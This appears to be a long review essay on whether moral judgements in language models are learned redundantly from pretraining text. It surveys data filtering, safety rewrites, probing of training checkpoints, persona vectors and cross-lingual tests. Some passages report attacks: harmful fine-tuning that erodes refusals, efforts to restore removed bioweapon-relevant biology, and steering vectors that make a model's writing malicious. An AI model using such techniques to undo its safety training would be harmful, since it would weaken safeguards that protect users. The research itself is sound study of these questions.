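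Li and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to tell toxic text from harmless text. On average, the probes were only about one percentage point more accurate in the model trained on 25 per cent 4chan data than in the model trained on none. This suggests that C4 alone had already taught most of what the average probe could detect, and that adding 4chan mainly sharpened the distinction in some parts of the network. However, C4 contains some abuse, so even the model without 4chan had seen toxic text. The 4chan data also differed from C4 in more than toxicity, so an equal amount of civil forum chat might have produced some of the same benefit.

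### Rewriting instead of removing

If removing harmful text also removes useful lessons, developers could keep the subject matter and change how the text treats it. Maini and colleagues used a language model to rewrite pages with safety scores of 1 to 3. One page, about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, contained a caption, a remark that such postcards had been popular souvenirs, and an empty comments section. The model turned it into a conversation in which a parent tells a child about racism and why the killings are a painful part of history. The rewrite made explicit a judgement that the original hardly expressed.

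The worst pages, with scores of 4 or 5, were rewritten as dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and explains why. These dialogues were then turned into "moral education", essays in the style of educational websites.

To compare these kinds of text, the researchers trained models with 1.7 billion parameters and gave each the usual post-training, including examples of refusing harmful requests, after which nearly all the models refused. The researchers then trained them further on school mathematics problems, which contain nothing harmful but tend to weaken earlier safety training. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests afterwards.

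| Pretraining text | Complied with harmful requests | Average on nine general tests |
|---|---|---|
| All pages, unchanged | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Only pages scored 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| Adding rewritten pages | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| Adding refusals as well | 25.1% | not given |
| Adding moral education as well | 20.0% | 42.9% |

Keeping only the safest pages made the model slightly less safe and left its general ability almost unchanged. Maini and colleagues think that a model which has never seen harmful material doesn't learn how to respond to it. Adding text helped much more than removing it. (With a further method, which marks unsafe passages during training and steers the model away from them when it writes, compliance fell to about 8 per cent.)

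The figures do not isolate the effect of the moral lessons, because each step added more text as well as a new kind of text, and the refusal dialogues closely resemble the behaviour that the test measures. Llama 3.1, the model that wrote the new pages, had been through post-training, so it may have passed on values that web text would not have taught. Tice and colleagues also added synthetic documents to an existing mix, though theirs were about AI. Both studies are better evidence of how much a developer can change a model's conduct by adding text than of how much web text already contributes to it.

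Maini and colleagues did not test moral judgement. The model trained only on the safest pages complied with harmful requests more often than the other models, but it might have condemned a disloyal friend just as readily.

### When the rewritten text arrives

The original experiment included the rewritten text from the start. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models of the same size on 600 billion tokens and varied when they introduced the rewritten pages and refusals. Some models were trained on this material from the beginning. Others started on safe text alone, and the researchers added the new material after 20 or 60 per cent of training, or not at all.

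Models that never saw the altered training text were the least safe before post-training. After post-training and further training on the same harmless mathematics problems, the safest models under ordinary conditions were those that had started seeing the altered text 20 per cent of the way through pretraining. When the researchers used the marks on unsafe passages to steer the models' writing, starting at the beginning of pretraining worked best. An early start did not make the models refuse more harmless requests under ordinary conditions, but it slightly increased such refusals with steering.

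Sam and colleagues describe the underlying data as fixed, but they acknowledge that models with an earlier start were trained on more of the safety text. A model that started at the beginning had 600 billion tokens of training with safety text in the mix, while one that started at 60 per cent had 240 billion. The benefit of starting early could therefore come partly from quantity, but quantity alone does not explain why starting at 20 per cent sometimes beat starting at the beginning. The researchers suggest that a model may benefit from learning how ordinary life works before it learns what can go wrong, but three starting points are too few to establish that.

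The same pages can affect a model differently depending on when they appear in training. Measuring redundancy by counting the documents that support a judgement does not account for this.

### Why technical knowledge is easier to remove

Filtering has worked much better against specialised knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted a model that knew little of the biology relevant to biological weapons. They compiled a list of technical terms from about 24,000 scientific documents and removed the 8.42 per cent of pretraining documents that contained at least two of those terms. They filtered the midtraining text similarly, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens.

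The filtered models did no better than chance on dangerous biology when they had to pick the right answer without seeing the alternatives side by side. They did as well as the unfiltered model on tests of law, history, common sense and other subjects. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models for another 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant papers. The filtered models resisted this far better than models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after pretraining. The filtered models could still use a fact when the prompt supplied it, so filtering had removed particular facts but not the ability to understand them.

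The same researchers ran attacks on a filtered model from Maini and colleagues. It did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered models did, so differences between laboratories' tests do not fully explain the contrast. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that the difference lies in what the filters target, because scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small subset of documents, while a tendency such as being abusive or following a set of principles requires no precise knowledge.

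On the overdetermination view, a model that already understands people has little left to learn about right and wrong. Let V be widely shared moral commitments and M a good predictive model of everything else. Then K(V | M), the length of the shortest description of V given M, is small, so a model may still learn most of V after the documents that state moral judgements are removed. By contrast, M hardly makes the result F of a particular virology experiment easier to describe. K(F | M) is close to K(F), and a model can learn the result only from documents that report it.

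Technical documents are also easier to find, since virologists, unlike people who write about disloyal friends, use words that hardly anyone else does.

A filter's mistakes also matter more when a judgement is widespread. Olmo 3's deduplicated web text contained 9.7 billion documents. Suppose that 10,000 of them reported a scientific result, and that 1 per cent, or 97 million, implied that betraying a friend is wrong. A filter that caught 99 per cent of each group would leave 100 documents with the scientific result and 970,000 with the moral judgement. To leave only 100 with the moral judgement, the filter could miss only about one in a million. The 1 per cent is invented, but the two cases would be alike only if the true figure were thousands of times smaller.

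This argument does not show that a judgement would survive training on contrary text, which had much stronger effects than deletion in earlier experiments. However, when O'Brien and colleagues mixed deliberately false biology into midtraining, they found no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that the documents, which a language model had rewritten one by one, did not form a coherent false account. If so, scattered stories praising traitors might also change a model's judgement less than a consistent body of writing that gives reasons for admiring them.

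### The untested case

As of December 2026, no one seems to have published an attempt to filter a shared moral judgement out of a pretraining corpus. The claim that such a judgement would survive filtering is therefore an inference from theory and from experiments that filtered toxic or biology text.

The closest completed experiments again concern grammar. Misra and Mahowald found that models could learn a construction without direct examples. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) reports similar results for a wide range of constructions, even in fairly small models trained on relatively little text. Plenty of text relates to moral judgements too, but grammar is more regular than morality, and people disagree less about it.

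Grammar is also easier to filter than moral content because software can find the relevant sentences. For *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026), researchers parsed every sentence in a small corpus and removed any that might directly teach one of two constructions. They accepted some false alarms to miss as little as possible, then checked a sample by hand. The filter removed 0.22 per cent of sentences for one construction and 0.067 per cent for the other. No parser can identify every sentence that implies betrayal is wrong. A language model could do the filtering, but it would make mistakes like the one about the sunglasses, and a cautious filter might remove so much fiction and conversation that the trained model understood people less well in general.

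One could make the filter stricter in stages. The first version would remove only pages that explicitly condemn betrayal, and the second would also remove pages that imply the judgement, such as stories in which a traitor loses his friends. Each version would need the same kind of control as the removal experiment proposed earlier. If a model still learned the judgement under the first filter but not the second, it would be learning it mostly from pages that imply it.

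If a filter did remove the judgement, researchers could try to teach it back, as O'Brien and colleagues did with biology. If a few hundred short stories were enough to restore it, including in situations unlike any in the stories, the filtered corpus must have already supplied nearly everything the model needed except the verdict. If the model still lacked the judgement after 300 million tokens of such stories, the filter would have removed something that the rest of human writing does not supply.

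## How early in training a model learns moral distinctions

Researchers can study redundancy without removing any text by measuring how much text a model needs before it can tell betrayal from ordinary behaviour. Developers usually shuffle a corpus before training, so the first 1 per cent is roughly a random sample of the whole. If a model has already learned a distinction from that sample, the other 99 per cent is largely redundant for learning it.

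Early learning is a harder test of redundancy than deleting a random half of the corpus. In the earlier example of 600 votes against 500, a random half nearly always gave the original verdict. A random 1 per cent would contain about six votes against five and would often reverse the verdict. Early learning also puts a lower bound on how many documents teach a distinction. If only 1,000 documents in a corpus taught it, the model would have processed about ten of them after 1 per cent of training.

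Early learning does not show that the lesson would survive targeted removal, or a later stretch of text that contradicted it.

### Probing a model every thousand steps

Most developers publish only the finished model, but the Allen Institute for AI also publishes checkpoints, copies saved during training, for its OLMo models. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) examines 37 checkpoints, spaced 1,000 steps apart, of a version of OLMo 2 with about a billion parameters. Each step covers about 2.1 million tokens, so the series spans about 76 billion tokens, or 3.5 per cent of the roughly 2.2 trillion the finished model was trained on.

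The test used 240 pairs of sentences, such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". For each sentence, Reblitz-Richardson recorded the activations at each of the model's 16 layers and averaged them over the words to get a list of numbers, h. A probe learned weights w and a constant b from four-fifths of the pairs, so that w·h + b was positive for morally loaded sentences and negative for neutral ones. The remaining pairs tested the probe.

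Before training, the average accuracy across layers was 59 per cent. It rose to 73 per cent at step 1,000 and 94 per cent at step 4,000, then hardly changed. By step 4,000, the model had trained on about 8 billion tokens, or 0.4 per cent of its eventual training. For the pairs about loyalty and betrayal, accuracy at the best layer rose from 62.5 per cent at step 1,000 to 100 per cent at step 3,000, although the test contained only 16 sentences.

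If 2.2 per cent of the eight billion tokens had moral content, as in the earlier illustration, the model would have seen over 180 million moral tokens, far more than the about five million words in the study of children's conversations. But a filter would have to remove more than 99.6 per cent of the moral text in the full 2.2 trillion tokens to leave less than that amount.

### Moral words and moral meaning

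A probe could do well on these pairs just by recognising words like "betrayed". A classifier that only counted words got 86 per cent right. Reblitz-Richardson therefore wrote another 200 pairs in which the action stays the same but the context changes how moral it is. In one pair, a woman lies to her parents either to protect her younger brother or to humiliate him. In another, a judge accepts a gift to free either an innocent prisoner or a guilty one.

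The table compares both kinds of moral pair with pairs that differ in sentiment ("excellent food" and "terrible food") or in grammar.

| Distinction | Accuracy from counting words | First step with 70% probe accuracy | Probe accuracy at step 36,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morally loaded word | 86% | 1,000 | 96% |
| Sentiment | 80% | 2,000 | 98% |
| Moral sense from context | 63% | 5,000 | 77% |
| Grammar | 59% | 6,000 | 77% |

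Probe accuracy on the context pairs passed 70 per cent at about 10 billion tokens, though the exact step ranged from 4,000 to 7,000 depending on which pairs the probe was trained on. The better word-counting does on a distinction, the earlier that distinction appears, so the timing could reflect how hard each test is. It therefore doesn't establish that models learn moral words before moral meaning.

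Each of the 200 pairs varied one of four things, which were the motive, the person affected, the consequence or the roles. For a better test, Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe on three of these kinds of pair and tested it on the fourth, which shared almost none of its contrasting words with the others. On the finished model, the probe was right 85 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for a word-counting classifier. Across the early checkpoints, the probe's accuracy rose from 55 per cent before the model was trained to about 82 per cent at step 9,000, or 19 billion tokens, and stayed there.

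The comparison is somewhat generous to the model. A word-counting classifier that has never met "humiliate" has no information about it, whereas a language model quickly learns that it is an unpleasant word, much like "hurt". A probe could exploit this without registering what the lie was for. Pleasantness cannot explain everything, because in some pairs the morally better sentence has the less pleasant word, as when a man gives his last loaf to a hungry stranger and not a wealthy one. Even so, a classifier that used ratings of each word's pleasantness would have been a fairer rival. (That pair also counts feeding the wealthy stranger as immoral, which seems harsh.)

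### Testing how firmly the model holds a distinction

Once a probe's accuracy reaches 95 per cent, it can hardly register further learning. Reblitz-Richardson therefore added random noise to the activations and looked for the level at which the probe failed:

σ* = the smallest σ for which accuracy on h + ε falls below 60 per cent

Here ε is random noise with standard deviation σ. A high σ* could mean that the two kinds of sentence are far apart in activation space, or that many parts of the network encode the distinction.

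The average σ* fell from 18.3 at step 4,000 to 4.7 at step 36,000, and late layers tolerated up to 15 times as much noise as early ones. These results initially suggested considerable hidden change, but activations in late layers are about eight times as large. The same amount of noise may therefore barely disturb a late layer while overwhelming an early one, regardless of how well either represents the distinction.

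Reblitz-Richardson repeated the test with noise scaled to the size of each layer's activations. The gap between late and early layers shrank to a factor of about two, and the average σ* was nearly flat after step 4,000, rising from 13.8 to 15.0. So most of the apparent change during later training came from changes in activation scale. The flat result is more interesting for redundancy, because another 68 billion tokens did not make the distinction much easier to read or much harder to disrupt.

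### Repeated rules and varied text

The noise test was more informative in a small experiment on repetition. Starting from the checkpoint at step 1,000, Reblitz-Richardson trained three copies of the model further, each on a different text. The first was fables and fairy tales by Aesop, the Grimms and Andersen, the second repeated template-generated declarations such as "Stealing is wrong", and the third was by Charles Darwin. The training used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged.

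The probe's best accuracy was 74 or 75 per cent on all three models, but the model trained on declarations was the easiest to disrupt. Its average σ* was 5.6, compared with 7.4 for the model trained on fables and 6.9 for the one trained on Darwin. Noise broke the distinction at 10 of its 16 layers, compared with 6 and 7 for the other two.

Scale affected this result too, because training on the declarations had left the model with smaller activations. A more precise analysis that corrected for this removed about two-thirds of the difference. The model trained on declarations still scored lowest, at 1.37 against 1.75 and 1.87, but the 95 per cent interval for its difference from the fables model was 0.01 to 0.91, which barely excludes zero.

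The model had largely memorised the templated declarations, which may explain why its grasp of the distinction was less secure. The published settings imply that it went through the fables, the shortest text, about eight times and the declarations about four, so the number of passes does not explain the difference. Repeating the same wording seems to have done more harm than rereading varied text. This agrees with Kazdan and colleagues' finding that restatements add little new information, and it suggests that many different stories about betrayal may teach a model more than the same number of copies of the rule.

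The experiment gives no evidence that moral stories are especially effective training text, since training on Darwin's writing worked about as well as training on the fables. It also used only one small model and one training run per text.

### How models arrange moral categories

A model can tell moral sentences from neutral ones without being able to tell disloyalty from unfairness. Reblitz-Richardson (2026) later studied the same checkpoints in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, training a separate probe for each of six moral categories, the five from Moral Foundations Theory plus liberty. Each probe's weights define a direction in activation space, and the cosine between two directions measures how much they overlap (0 for not at all, 1 for completely).

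In the finished model, the six moral directions were clearly distinct but partly overlapped, with an average cosine of about 0.26. Six probes for non-moral distinctions, such as tense and formality, had an average cosine of 0.013. The overlap between the moral directions developed early in training. Their average cosine was 0.06 before training, 0.31 at step 2,000 and 0.34 at step 5,000, then fell slightly to 0.29 at step 36,000. So their rough arrangement was in place after 4 to 10 billion tokens.

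The six directions may share something that isn't specifically moral. Sentences about cruelty and betrayal are also emotional, and the study didn't compare them with equally emotional but morally neutral sentences. Liga (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, found a similar problem with attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. Using 227 pairs of short phrases and 14 models, Liga located the heads that changed a model's answers to moral prompts. Those heads carried about the same share of the effect when the phrases concerned etiquette, prudence, beauty or the quality of evidence, so they seem to serve judgements of good and bad in general. A model could learn to make such judgements from restaurant reviews as well as from stories about friends, which would make what it learns even more redundant in web text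 but less distinctively moral.

Moral Foundations Theory also predicts that care, fairness and liberty, which protect individuals, will form one group, and that loyalty, authority and purity, which bind communities, will form another. The models showed no sign of this grouping. However, six categories can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways, so the smallest p-value the test could produce was 0.10, above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

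Reblitz-Richardson also trained probes on dilemmas, such as one in which a nurse breaks the rules to give a dying patient an unapproved painkiller. The directions for the two values in conflict accounted for about 12 per cent of each dilemma's direction, compared with about 4 per cent for pairs of unrelated values. Much of the rest may reflect the style of the dilemmas, which read more like stories than the other sentences did. The result suggests that a model registers which values are in conflict, but it doesn't show which value the model would put first.

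### What post-training changes

The OLMo 2 models in these studies were fairly small. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) compared seven base models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, with the assistants built from them. They used about 200 short scenarios for each of five moral categories to find the direction that separated each category from the others or from breaches of mere convention. They then checked whether these directions also worked on hand-labelled Reddit comments.

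All five directions met the minimum standard for success in all seven base models: a comment from the category outscored a comparison comment more than 55 per cent of the time, when chance would give 50. Many of the differences were small, with score distributions between 0.16 and 0.71 standard deviations apart. Loyalty was the weakest category, with a median difference of 0.24, and authority was the strongest, at 0.39. This may be related to how seldom people mention loyalty in conversation and private posts, but with only five categories it could easily be a coincidence.

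Post-training altered these distinctions differently in each model family. It strengthened care in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and purity in Mistral, weakened all five categories in the smallest Qwen2.5 model, and hardly affected the largest Llama. It also made the directions more consistent in the Llama models. Moral comments scored on the wrong side of the baseline at 33 per cent of the layers in the smaller Llama base model, but at only 4 per cent after post-training. Yu and colleagues conclude that post-training adjusts an existing moral structure rather than building one.

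Adding one of these directions to a model's activations while it filled in a moral questionnaire raised its score for the matching value, and subtracting the direction lowered it. In 68 of 70 cases, the change in score was roughly proportional to the amount added or subtracted. This is stronger evidence than a probe can give, because a probe may detect information that the model never uses. However, the test covered only questionnaire answers, which may have little to do with how a model treats somebody's secrets.

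### Learning to play the villain

A base model has to write cruel characters as well as kind ones. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for the point at which models learn to do this. They gave checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 a description of a malicious or kind character called Alex and had the model continue sentences, such as one about Alex finding a neighbour's lost wallet. Another language model selected the continuations that were coherent and fitted the character. The researchers averaged the activations for each version of Alex and subtracted the kind average from the malicious one. Adding the result, which they call a persona vector, to the model's activations should make its writing more malicious.

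Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22 per cent of pretraining, as soon as the model could write coherently enough for the method to work. The malicious vector's effect levelled off after about 12 billion tokens. Vectors for flattery and rudeness also appeared early, but the humour vector had barely begun to work by the end of pretraining.

Adding the malicious vector to the finished base model raised the average malice rating by about 13 points on a 100-point scale, from below 2. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, but they also worked on the assistant that developers later built from the model. Post-training reduced their effect, mostly at the stage that trains on pairs of better and worse answers. The persistence was less clear in another model, Apertus. Malicious vectors from the first 13 trillion of its 15 trillion training tokens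 hardly affected the finished assistant.

These results support the claim that web text encodes moral distinctions redundantly. They also show that this redundancy guarantees little about how a model will behave, since a model that learns the difference between kindness and malice from 12 billion tokens learns to write both kind and malicious characters.

Other work found that changing a model's activations could steer its output only much later in training. In *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*, She, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to make checkpoints of a model called CrystalCoder sound angry by adding a direction for anger to its activations. This had no notable effect until about 68 per cent of the way through training, although the model could write angrily when prompted well before then.

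The results may conflict partly because the methods differed. She and colleagues used the same scaling factor at every checkpoint, while Moskvoretskii and colleagues adjusted the push to the size of the activations, which changes during training. The same problem made the first version of the noise test misleading. The two groups also studied different models and mostly different traits. Until someone applies both methods to the same checkpoints, the safer conclusion is that a model can represent a distinction long before that representation reliably controls its output.

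### Drawing moral verdicts from base models

Probes learn from labelled examples, so part of the moral knowledge could come from the researcher who wrote the labels. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, avoided this with a method called Internal Coherence Maximization, which has a base model label moral claims as true or false without seeing any human answers. It looks for the set of labels that gives the highest value of

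Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labels)

Here xᵢ is a claim, such as that it is polite to quit a job without notice, yᵢ is its proposed label, and p is the probability the model assigns to that label after reading all the other claims and their labels. A penalty rules out contradictions, such as labeling both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" as true. The search starts with a few random labels and proposes changes one at a time. It keeps changes that raise the total and occasionally accepts one that doesn't, to avoid getting stuck.

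The researchers tried this on four base models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. On 2,024 everyday moral judgements sampled from the Commonsense Norm Bank, at least 81 per cent of each model's labels agreed with the human ones. When asked directly, the smallest Llama base model had scored only slightly above chance. The new labels were also more accurate than the corresponding assistants' answers. Training a base model on its own labels worked about as well as training it on human ones.

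Results on the ETHICS benchmark varied with the kind of question. On questions about everyday right and wrong, accuracy rose from 65 to 86 per cent in the smaller Llama and from 67 to 96 per cent in Mistral. On questions labelled utilitarian, it rose only from 52 to 60 per cent in the smaller Llama and from 49 to 60 per cent in Mistral. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of weighing consequences. But their example question is which of two afternoons playing hide-and-seek was more pleasant, so the low scores may be weak evidence about moral judgement.

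A further test used statements about whether 213 groups of people, such as homeless people and Norwegians, have each of 38 human rights. Base models were wrong on 12 per cent of the statements, assistants on 10 per cent and the new labels on 4 per cent. The improvement was smallest for religion, sexual orientation and gender identity, where people also disagree more.

This is the best evidence so far that pretraining alone teaches a model enough to sort everyday acts into right and wrong, though the high scores should be discounted somewhat. The people who wrote and checked the ETHICS questions lived in the United States, Canada and Britain, so agreement with them could reflect one population's morality. Some of the questions also came from a Reddit forum where users judge quarrels, and the models' training data may have included the same threads with the verdicts attached.

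A coherent set of labels may also reflect something other than morality. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested related methods on mathematics problems with distracting features added. It reports that most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy when the distraction was sycophancy, but usually less than 5 when it was punctuation. Its explanation is that such methods find whichever distinction is most prominent in the model. In stories about betrayal, that could be whether the characters sound friendly. One could test this by writing stories in which the traitor is charming and the loyal friend is rude, then checking whether the labels match how the characters speak or what they do.

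Even correct labels would not show that a model endorses the moral distinctions it knows. The smaller Llama could sort moral claims quite well after an elaborate search, yet its direct answers were close to guesses. Whether a model acts on those distinctions is a further question. Alizadeh and colleagues used the labels to train a scoring model, then used its scores to train an assistant. This assistant's answers won 72 per cent of comparisons with those of an assistant trained on human labels. But the comparison covered only what the assistants wrote, and did not test whether either would keep a friend's secret when it could gain by revealing it.

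## Whether moral judgements agree across languages and cultures

The first few billion tokens of a shuffled corpus come from the same writers as the rest. A model that learns to condemn betrayal early in training has therefore needed little text, but nearly all of that text may have come from one mostly English-speaking population. Training models on separate languages is a harder test. Training a model only on Czech amounts to deleting every English, Arabic and Chinese page at once, a far larger deletion than any in the removal experiments. If a Czech model and an Arabic model both condemn a man who sells his friend's secret, neither the Czech nor the Arabic text was necessary for learning that judgement.

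How strong this evidence is depends on how separately people wrote the two bodies of text. Czech and Arabic speakers both read translated novels and news-agency stories, and both watch subtitled American films. The formula for correlated survey answers applies here too. If what any two of 20 languages teach had a correlation of 0.5, the 20 languages would be worth only

20 / (1 + 19 × 0.5) ≈ 1.9

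independent ones. The 0.5 is invented, but it shows that a long list of languages can add up to rather little evidence.

### Many languages, one set of parameters

Most researchers have taken an easier approach and asked one multilingual model the same question in several languages. The answers are not independent tests, because the same parameters produce all of them. Training on an English page about a traitor changes those parameters, which can change what the model later writes in Hindi. Kazdan and colleagues showed this directly using translated web pages. They found that the changes from a page and its translation were more alike in more capable models.

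Developers want this because it lets languages with little text benefit from those with a lot. But, as *Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (Aksoy, 2024) explains, languages also compete for a model's limited capacity, and those with little text can end up poorly represented. English usually has by far the most text. Only about 7 per cent of GPT-3's training text was in other languages, according to *Knowledge of cultural moral norms in large language models* (Ramezani and Xu, 2023).

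When asked in Hindi, a multilingual model may condemn betrayal because it learned to do so from English text, or approve of it because it misunderstood the question.

### Five models with one language each

A cleaner experiment would use a separate model for each language. Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues (2022) came close to this in *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models*, using small models of an older type that learn to fill in missing words. They compared separate models for Arabic, Chinese, Czech, English and German with XLM-R, a single model trained on all five languages and many more.

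To get moral scores, the researchers put verbs into ten template questions, such as "Should I [verb]?", and averaged each model's internal representations of the resulting questions for each verb. They then found the direction along which these averages varied most. It ran roughly from bad acts to good ones, so an act's position along it served as its score, from −1 for very bad to 1 for very good. The separate models' scores correlated with people's ratings of the same acts at 0.76 to 0.86.

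The table shows how closely the scores in different languages matched.

| Languages compared | Separate models | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| English and German | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| English and Chinese | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| English and Czech | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| English and Arabic | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Czech and Arabic | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Average of all ten pairs | 0.90 | 0.89 |

The separate models agreed with each other as much as the languages within the shared model did, so the agreement can't all come from shared parameters. Sharing a model brought German and Chinese closer to English, which the researchers interpret as possible interference from English. It also moved Czech and Arabic further apart. These two languages had the least text in the shared model, at 4.4 and 5.4 gigabytes, while their separate models were trained on 80 and 24 gigabytes.

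The models were less separate than they look, because Hämmerl and colleagues first trained them all on translations of the same English dataset of sentence pairs. They did this because the models' raw representations gave mostly poor results. The dataset was not about morality, but it may have given the models something in common. Without this step, the Chinese model's scores had a correlation of 0.70 with the human ratings, but the English model's had −0.13, so the untuned scores are too erratic to tell us much. The test phrases were also translations and were not chosen to bring out cultural differences. They mostly concern acts that people everywhere judge alike, so the result bears on shared commitments and hardly at all on contested judgements.

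The scores were also crude. When Hämmerl and colleagues tested film subtitles, the German model scored "Verräter wie Sie!" at −0.56, but the English model scored its translation, "Traitors like you!", at 0.19, probably because of the words "like you". Some apparent moral disagreements between languages come from coincidences of spelling. The shared model scored the German for "pure poison" as good, apparently because the German word for poison is "Gift". It also scored Czech sentences about murderers as good, perhaps because the Czech word for a murderer resembles a Russian word for a doctor.

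A modern version would train text-generating models on equal amounts of each language and test them on stories written by native speakers. Three runs in each of six languages would cost about $3,000 at the size and prices assumed for the small removal experiment. The hard part would be removing translated text from each corpus, but agreement across languages would be much less informative otherwise.

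We can also compare texts from different cultures without training a model on them. In *Probing Narrative Morals*, Mitran, Wu and Piper (2025) had language models answer a questionnaire about what characters do in 2,697 folktales from 55 countries, after checking the method against human readers. They found considerable consistency in the tales' moral content, with some regional differences. An earlier study, *Cross-Cultural Analysis of Human Values, Morals, and Biases in Folk Tales* (2023), reported that the most prevalent values and morals differed between cultures. Both findings could be right, since two cultures may both condemn treachery while one tells many more stories about it. Folktales also spread between countries, so the 55 countries represent fewer than 55 independent traditions.

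### Predicting what people in 55 countries think

Researchers can use surveys to check whether models capture where people agree and disagree. In the wave of the World Values Survey that researchers have mostly used, people in 55 countries rated how justifiable 19 things were, including divorce, bribery and political violence. Countries disagreed most about sex before marriage and homosexuality, and least about stealing property and violence against other people, where the variance between countries was about a fourteenth as large.

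Ramezani and Xu tested models trained almost entirely on English. For each country and topic, they compared the probability a model gave to a sentence such as "In [country], getting a divorce is always justifiable" with the probability of the same sentence ending in "never justifiable". They did this with five pairs of opposite endings and averaged the differences in log probability.

GPT-3's scores had a correlation of 0.85 with English speakers' ratings of 100 norms, most of them widely accepted. For particular topics in particular countries, the correlation fell to 0.41, and for the largest GPT-2 model tested it was only 0.21. The predictions were better for rich Western countries than for others. GPT-3's scores also made theft look more controversial across countries than abortion.

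Not all of GPT-3's errors were in the direction one would expect from a model shaped by Western opinion. It made people in poorer and non-Western countries look more accepting of wife-beating and political violence than they were, which looks like a stereotype. But it also made people in rich Western countries look less accepting of homosexuality and divorce than they were. Older text, or text from the more conservative half of those countries, might explain the second error.

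Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?*, used a similar method on five small models. They concluded that models understate the differences between countries and rate most things as more acceptable than people do. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average survey rating was −0.58, while the models' averages ranged from 0.10 to 0.47. The average variance between countries was 0.075 in the survey and at most 0.021 in any model. No model's scores reliably showed which topics were controversial.

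The finding about acceptability is doubtful. The researchers counted missing answers as 0 on a scale whose lowest real answer was 1, which makes people look stricter than they were. A difference in log probabilities has no natural midpoint to compare with the middle of a survey scale. If "right" is a more common word than "wrong", a model will seem to approve of everything. The flattening is harder to dismiss, but all five models had fewer than a billion parameters, and two of them dated from 2019.

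*Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper from the same group, tested larger models. Gemma, with 9 billion parameters, reached a correlation of 0.44 with the World Values Survey. Llama 2, with 70 billion, reached −0.33, which is worse than the 0.21 of the smallest GPT-2. Llama 2 is unlikely to have learned less about the world's morals than a model a six-hundredth of its size, so the method probably misses much of what models have learned. GPT-4o did far better than most, but the researchers could not see its probabilities and had to ask it directly for a rating, which may have been the fairer test.

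These prompts are also about what people in a particular country believe, so even a perfect score would be evidence of knowledge, not endorsement. A model could predict Egyptian and Swedish views on divorce exactly and still give everyone the same marriage advice.

### The same kinds of dilemma in six languages

*One Model, Many Morals* comes closer to measuring a model's own verdicts. It tested 13 open models, with 2 to 70 billion parameters, in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. Two of its four benchmarks, ETHICS and MoralExceptQA, use English speakers' judgements as the right answers, and a third, CMoralEval, uses Chinese speakers' judgements. The researchers translated these three into the other languages. The fourth, UniMoral, needed no translation because people had judged its dilemmas separately in each language.

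On UniMoral, the models' answers matched English speakers' judgements much better than Hindi speakers'. The weighted F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi, where 1 is a perfect match. If a model took on the morals of whatever language it was using, these scores should be about equal. On the Chinese benchmark, the models did best in Russian, at 0.51, with English, Chinese and Spanish close behind.

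The low Hindi score probably reflects trouble with the task more than a distinct morality in Hindi text. If the dilemmas were evenly divided between two answers, a model that gave the same answer every time would score 0.33. Bad translation does not explain the gap, because the study's checks suggest that the translations mostly kept their meaning, and UniMoral involves no translation. However, people may have been harder to predict in some languages than in others.

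The models' explanations differed less across languages than their verdicts. The researchers had another model classify the ethical theories used in the answers of Qwen3.5-27B, the best performer. Utilitarianism, which judges acts by their consequences, was the most common theory in every language except Hindi, where duty-based ethics was. An expert checked 40 of these explanations and broadly agreed with the labels. Asking a model to reason step by step may favour utilitarianism, since consequences are easy to list.

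The study also tested whether the models' choices followed the values of the people who had judged the UniMoral dilemmas, as measured by a moral foundations questionnaire. How much these people cared about preventing harm did not predict the models' choices in any of the six languages, and in Arabic, Chinese and Hindi none of their values did. So the differences between languages do not look like adaptation to local morals. Aksoy gave four models such a questionnaire in eight languages and also found that their answers varied considerably by language.

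### Tracing answers back to the training text

The same study searched OLMo 2's training data for phrases from the model's answers in all six languages. DCLM, a large collection of web text, supplied over 90 per cent of the documents that matched the English answers. It supplied only 18 per cent for the Russian answers, where more of the matches came from midtraining and post-training data. The matching documents were usually in the same language as the answer. The share was 97 per cent for English, 89 per cent for Chinese and 85 per cent for Spanish, and even higher for the other three languages.

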